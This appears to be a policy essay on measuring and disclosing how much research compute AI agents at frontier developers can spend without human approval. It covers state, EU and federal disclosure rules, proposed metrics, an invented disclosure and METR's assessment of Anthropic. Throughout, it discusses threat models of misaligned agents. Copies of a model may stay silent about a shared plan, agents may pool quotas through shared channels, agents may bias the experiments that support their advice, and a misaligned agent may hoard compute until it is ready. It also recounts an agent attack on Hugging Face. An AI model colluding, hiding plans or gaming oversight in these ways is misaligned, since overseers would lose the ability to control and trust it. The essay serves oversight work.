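A plan is also harder to keep secret when it involves many agents. If each of 700 agents had an independent 1% chance of reporting the plan to a person, the chance that none of them did would be 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or less than one in a thousand. But copies of the same model aren't independent, so they might all stay quiet. A developer can improve its odds of learning about the plan by using several unrelated models and by making it easy for agents to report each other.

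The answer can therefore change from week to week. A thousand agents that work separately on Monday may be working as a group by Friday because one of them found a shared folder. A developer that sets quotas for individual agents should also control the channels they could use to pool their quotas.

### The company owns the results

The last objection is that research makes the company powerful, not the AI. If an agent discovers a better training method, the company owns it, decides whether to use it and keeps the profit. The agent can't sign a contract or sue for its share.

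The developer's ownership of the compute makes it harder for an AI to turn that compute into money. Ownership matters less for steering research, because an AI can influence its successor's training without owning the successor. It also matters little for stolen passwords or newly discovered security flaws, which are useful to anyone who knows about them.

An AI could also have power through the company. Cunningham and colleagues expect that in a rapid acceleration, even small differences in skill between developers could become large differences in power over the world. Stix and colleagues worry that a company could gain such power unnoticed, especially if it kept its best systems for itself, and that this could disrupt democratic institutions. Their concern is the company's power, but an AI would share in that power if the company followed its advice.

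That influence would depend on people continuing to follow the agents' advice. Agents that control the experiments can produce evidence for their own recommendations, so the company would need a way to check them without relying on the same agents. It could reserve part of its experimental compute for people to repeat the agents' most important results. If that took 5% of the 100,000 GPUs, it would cost about $110 million a year at the rental price, five times as much as the agents' 1%.

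## What developers disclose about their agents' compute

If a developer let its agents use a tenth of its experimental compute without asking for approval, it probably wouldn't have to tell the public or a regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily publish figures about their agents, but none covers how much compute the agents can use without approval. Laws on frontier AI have begun to cover internal use, mostly by requiring companies to describe risks.

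### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, places its main duties on companies that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) points to a clause that requires the framework to cover catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its own models. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, normally every three months.

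SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations only determines who has to comply. A training run of that size costs about $225 million at 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. Agents could use more compute than that on thousands of small experiments without training any one model near the threshold. SB 53 doesn't require companies to disclose how much compute agents use or control, so a company could probably meet the clause on internal use with a few paragraphs about monitoring.

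New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires safety documents from frontier developers. It doesn't appear to require a figure for agents' compute either. In *Handoff*, Pistillo and colleagues suggest using the reports that both states require to disclose how much research a company has handed to agents. Lawmakers then wouldn't need to create a new kind of report, though they might still have to clarify that the existing duties cover this subject.

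California may require more disclosure. On 16 November 2026, the state's Government Operations Agency sent the governor recommendations for strengthening California's AI safety laws. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the agency recommended requiring companies to report automation levels, much as Anthropic does voluntarily. Such reports would make companies easier to compare, but a company could report that agents lead half of its research without saying whether those agents may spend $500 or $5 million on an experiment.

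### Whether European law covers a model that stays inside

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes the compute used to train each model. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The documented figure covers only training, so it would stay the same even if the finished model then directed ten times as much compute in experiments.

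It is also unclear whether the Act applies to a model that a company uses only internally. This matters because companies use powerful models internally before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and never intended to release the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

The arguments for coverage start from Article 2(1), which defines the Act's scope. It covers providers that put an AI system "into service", which the Act defines to include supplying a system for the provider's own use in the Union. A company whose researchers in Paris use an internal agent might therefore be covered. The article also applies to organisations in the Union that use AI systems, and to providers elsewhere if people in the Union use a system's output. That might include a company whose agent works only in California, if Europeans use a model the agent helped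 to train.

Whether the EU AI Act covers internal use is less clear for general-purpose models than for the systems built on them. Recital 97, which helps to interpret the Act, says that a provider's obligations should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A company could call its research an internal process, but agents that do most of the work on its next commercial model are arguably essential to a product.

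One of the two exceptions used to argue against coverage is Article 2(6), which excludes AI developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. A research agent seems to fit, but many internal models also write sales emails or answer legal questions, which makes "sole purpose" hard to claim. It is also debatable whether developing a commercial product counts as scientific research.

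Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. A developer could argue that everything its unreleased models do is part of developing them. That defence is fairly good for a model that engineers are still testing, but much weaker for an agent that has been running experiments every day for three months, because the product under development is then the agent's successor.

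Pistillo, who also led the *Handoff* report, considers the question open but argues that the scope and the exceptions can be consistent if each has its most plausible meaning. A court might disagree, and a company deciding what to report has little reason to choose the broadest reading.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models partly avoids the problem, because companies that sign it make their own commitments. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, and signatories share safety and security reports on their models with the EU's AI Office. These reports would be a sensible place for a figure on discretionary compute. However, Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed frameworks, including the Code and SB 53, "largely stop short" of requiring specific information about what companies have given to agents.

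### Proposals in Congress

They make the same criticism of the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026 with five cosponsors. The bill would require developers to have safety frameworks, provide for independent organisations to verify what companies do, and give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers. To use those powers against a company's agents, the secretary would need to know roughly how much compute the agents had, and the ordinary reports might not include that figure.

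On 29 August, Representative George Whitesides announced a bipartisan bill to monitor AI systems that improve themselves. A regulator monitoring such systems would have to decide what to measure, and discretionary compute would be an obvious candidate.

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June, and its chief scientist asked for mandatory safety rules in September. Pistillo and colleagues cite the blueprint and the Whitesides announcement when they warn against policymakers "flying blind". OpenAI's support makes some federal requirement more likely, but a company can sincerely want mandatory tracking and still prefer a measure that places little burden on it, such as the share of code that agents write.

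### Fourteen metrics

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for following the automation of AI research. Some are experiments, such as tests of whether a company's oversight would catch an AI told to sabotage research. Others are surveys or records that a company could collect as it works. Five of them bear on compute budgets:

| Metric | What a company would report | What it would leave out |
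|---|---|---|
| Compute distribution | How much compute goes to each kind of research activity | Whether a person or an agent launched the jobs |
| Capital share | Compute as a percentage of all research spending | What the compute was for |
| AI permission lists | Which actions AI may take, and with how much human approval | How much compute those actions use |
| AI in high-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as approving training runs | Thousands of small decisions that add up |
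| Subversion incidents | Known attempts by AI to subvert research | Attempts that nobody noticed |

None of these metrics measures discretionary compute on its own. A company could estimate it by taking its compute for experiments from the first metric and using the permission list to pick out the jobs that agents may launch alone, but it would need to connect the list to its job records. Chan and colleagues rate compute distribution, capital share and permission lists as fairly easy for companies to report, though someone would first have to build a system for classifying compute.

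The capital share, the fraction of research spending that goes to compute, is the easiest measure to calculate but also the easiest to misread, because it depends on the price of compute. If a company spends $1.2 billion on research compute and $400 million on the rest of its research, its capital share is 75%. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour between October 2025 and March 2026. If the company paid that increase on all of its chips, its capital share would rise to 81% even if its agents did the same work.

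Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for some metrics, possibly publishing only industry totals. The metrics they consider most promising include compute distribution and capital share but not permission lists. A government that received only those metrics would know how large a company's experiments were but not who controlled them. Industry totals could also hide one developer's unusually high figure. If three developers of equal size let agents control 2%, 3% and 55% of their experimental compute, the published average would be 20%.

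*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that Chan and colleagues propose no clear limit at which any such metric would indicate too much risk. Anthropic has published some figures of this kind but hasn't said what figure would make it restrict its agents. The paper also points out that Anthropic's metrics don't show whether staff understand what their agents are doing. A company could report that people approved 95% of its agents' jobs even if those people couldn't have explained most of the experiments.

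This is a good objection to treating disclosure as a safeguard in itself, but a weaker objection to collecting the figures. Nobody can set a sensible limit on discretionary compute without knowing whether the current level is 1% or 40%.

### The measure in *Handoff*

Pistillo and colleagues want a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to quickly write a minimum standard. Companies would report to the government confidentially or through the documents that state and federal laws require, and independent assessors would check what they reported. Existing model reports can't serve this purpose because they describe individual models at release rather than how a company organises its research.

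The proposed standard has one part on the review of agents' work and another on decisions. For review, companies would report how many planted flaws got past both automated monitors and people, and how long people took to review and fix a flagged problem. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review 50 records a week, a backlog that would take almost two years to clear. They suggest treating a sharp rise in review time as an alarm for governments.

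In the part on decisions, companies would report automation levels for each kind of task and flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. They would also list the decisions that they reserve for people and describe any case in which an agent made one anyway. In the same part, they would report discretionary compute and agents' access to training runs and to the tests used to evaluate models.

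The measure usefully covers the compute that agents *can* allocate, so a large quota counts even in a month when they barely use it. It also covers groups of agents that can coordinate. Agents partly pooled their budgets in the attack on Hugging Face, so a limit on each agent separately would be hard to take seriously.

Pistillo and colleagues say little else about how to calculate the figure. They don't choose a unit or a reporting period, or explain how to tell which agents are able to coordinate. They also set no level at which a government should act. That is reasonable for a first proposal, but each of these choices could make the reported number several times larger or smaller.

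### An invented disclosure

Suppose a developer has 100,000 GPUs for research and reports on one quarter, or about 2,190 hours. All figures here are invented, and the dollar values assume $2.50 per GPU-hour.

| Item | Amount | GPU-hours | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research compute | 100% | 219 million | $548 million |
| Launched by agents | 60% | 131 million | $329 million |
| Launched by agents without approval of each job | 8% | 17.5 million | $44 million |
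| Largest single job launched without approval | | 40,000 | $100,000 |
| Largest pool open to one coordinating group | | 3.5 million | $8.8 million |

People individually approved most of the jobs in the 60%. The discretionary compute is the 8%, which is equivalent to 8,000 GPUs running all quarter.

The last two rows show why a cap on job size isn't enough. An agent must ask before spending more than $100,000 on one job, but a group with access to the largest pool could launch 88 jobs of that size. At the $4 per agent-hour from Anthropic's study of ten failures, it could instead keep about 1,000 copies of a model working for the whole quarter, which is more than the number of agents that attacked Hugging Face.

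The 8% depends on what counts as approval. A researcher might approve a project once, and the agent might then launch 500 jobs for it. If the company counts that decision as approval of all 500, and three quarters of its discretionary compute goes to projects like this, it could report 2%. It could also count approval by an AI monitor, as in the ten-failures study, and report close to zero. A standard would have to define approval as a person having looked at that particular job.

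The company would also have to choose whether to count the compute agents used or the compute they could have used. If agents used only 17.5 million GPU-hours but their quotas added up to 50 million, they had authority over 23% of the research compute. Pistillo and colleagues' wording suggests counting the larger figure, which is also better for judging risk, because an agent planning something harmful might leave its quota unused until it was ready.

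The size of the largest pool is the hardest figure to get right. OpenAI meant to isolate its agents in the ExploitGym evaluation, so before the summer of 2026 it would presumably have said that they couldn't coordinate and reported the budget of a single agent. In fact, about 1,200 agents were sharing a message board. A cautious company could also report a worst case in which all its agents find a way to communicate. For the hypothetical developer, the worst-case pool would be at least the full 17.5 million GPU-hours, five times the reported pool.

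A quarterly total can also hide a short burst. A group using 20,000 GPUs could use the whole 3.5 million GPU-hours in about a week. The report would be more useful if it gave the largest number of GPUs that agents could hold at once.

### What METR could check at Anthropic

The closest outsiders have come to checking figures like these is METR's assessment of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training and compute, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR doesn't accept payment for such work, but AI companies have given it free tokens and access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

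METR estimated that Anthropic's progress was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic published an earlier estimate of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model, which was lower because it left out newer, unreleased models.

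METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. On a simple reading, without AI Anthropic would have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. AI mostly assisted researchers, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

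METR was confident that the speedup didn't come from faster growth in "training compute", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. As quoted, this doesn't rule out that experimental compute contributed, since it could have grown faster without making any final run larger. METR also saw no major bottleneck, in compute or anything else, that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the work.

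Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said a speedup above two seemed plausible. In its public assessment, METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

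The public statement that the figure was less than two was true, since it was 1.97, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. A company could report its agents' compute in the same way, saying "less than 10%" when the figure was 9.8%, so a standard should require the number itself or a narrow range.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic seemed to have crossed that threshold already, based on her reading of METR's report and the policy. Anthropic had said only that it might cross it soon. METR (2026) had also reviewed an earlier risk report, from February, and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small, vaguely worded staff survey.

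Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and used that right heavily. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than silent redaction, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement as well as its honesty.

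METR had also planned to verify how much of Anthropic's compute went to safety. Pistillo and colleagues report that this check was removed from the assessment midway, but they don't give a reason. Anthropic had already published a figure that could be checked, about 6% for a sample week in July.

Checking the share of compute used for safety research would have given auditors practice for checking the share used by agents. Both checks require an auditor to sort job records into categories and compare the totals with what the company reported. Sorting jobs by purpose is hard because an experiment on making models follow instructions could count as safety research or as product development. Sorting them by who launched them should be easier if agents have their own accounts. If agents work through their users' accounts, the records may show only a researcher's name.

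### Secrecy, security and gaming

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

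Publishing a research method could make the race faster and more dangerous, which is a serious argument for hiding methods. The argument is less convincing for the figures in the invented disclosure. If a rival learned that agents launched the jobs that used 60% of another company's research compute, it would know that handing experiments to agents was practical, but not how to do it. Anthropic's registration statement already gives its total spending on compute, because investors need it. The size of the largest job is more sensitive, since it could reveal an unannounced training run.

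A company could reduce these drawbacks by publishing the shares a quarter late and giving the rest to a regulator in confidence. But the public would then have to rely on the regulator for the confidential information, much as readers of METR's assessment rely on METR.

The security objection applies mostly to thresholds and permission lists. If a company announced that nobody reviews jobs below 40,000 GPU-hours, an intruder who had stolen an employee's account would know how large a job to run. A misaligned agent would probably know its own quota already, but it might not know how often people inspect small jobs or which shared services they monitor. Published reports can also end up in the training data of later models. These details should stay confidential, but totals such as the 8% would help an attacker very little.

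The hardest objection to answer is that companies can game the measure. Once a regulator watches the share of compute that agents use without approval, a company can lower it by asking researchers to approve jobs in batches of a thousand. Agents would have just as much freedom, and researchers would have less time for the jobs that deserved attention. This could happen without the company intending it, because a manager might start approving jobs in batches just to meet a target.

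Pistillo and colleagues' test with planted proposals would catch some of it. If people approve 99% of agents' jobs and reject only 5% of the planted flawed ones, their approval means very little. Pistillo and colleagues propose the test only for the major decisions that a company reserves for people, but a regulator could extend it to a random sample of ordinary jobs and ask for the rejection rate alongside the 8%. A company would find it harder to game both figures, because anyone who approved a thousand jobs with one click would also approve the planted ones.
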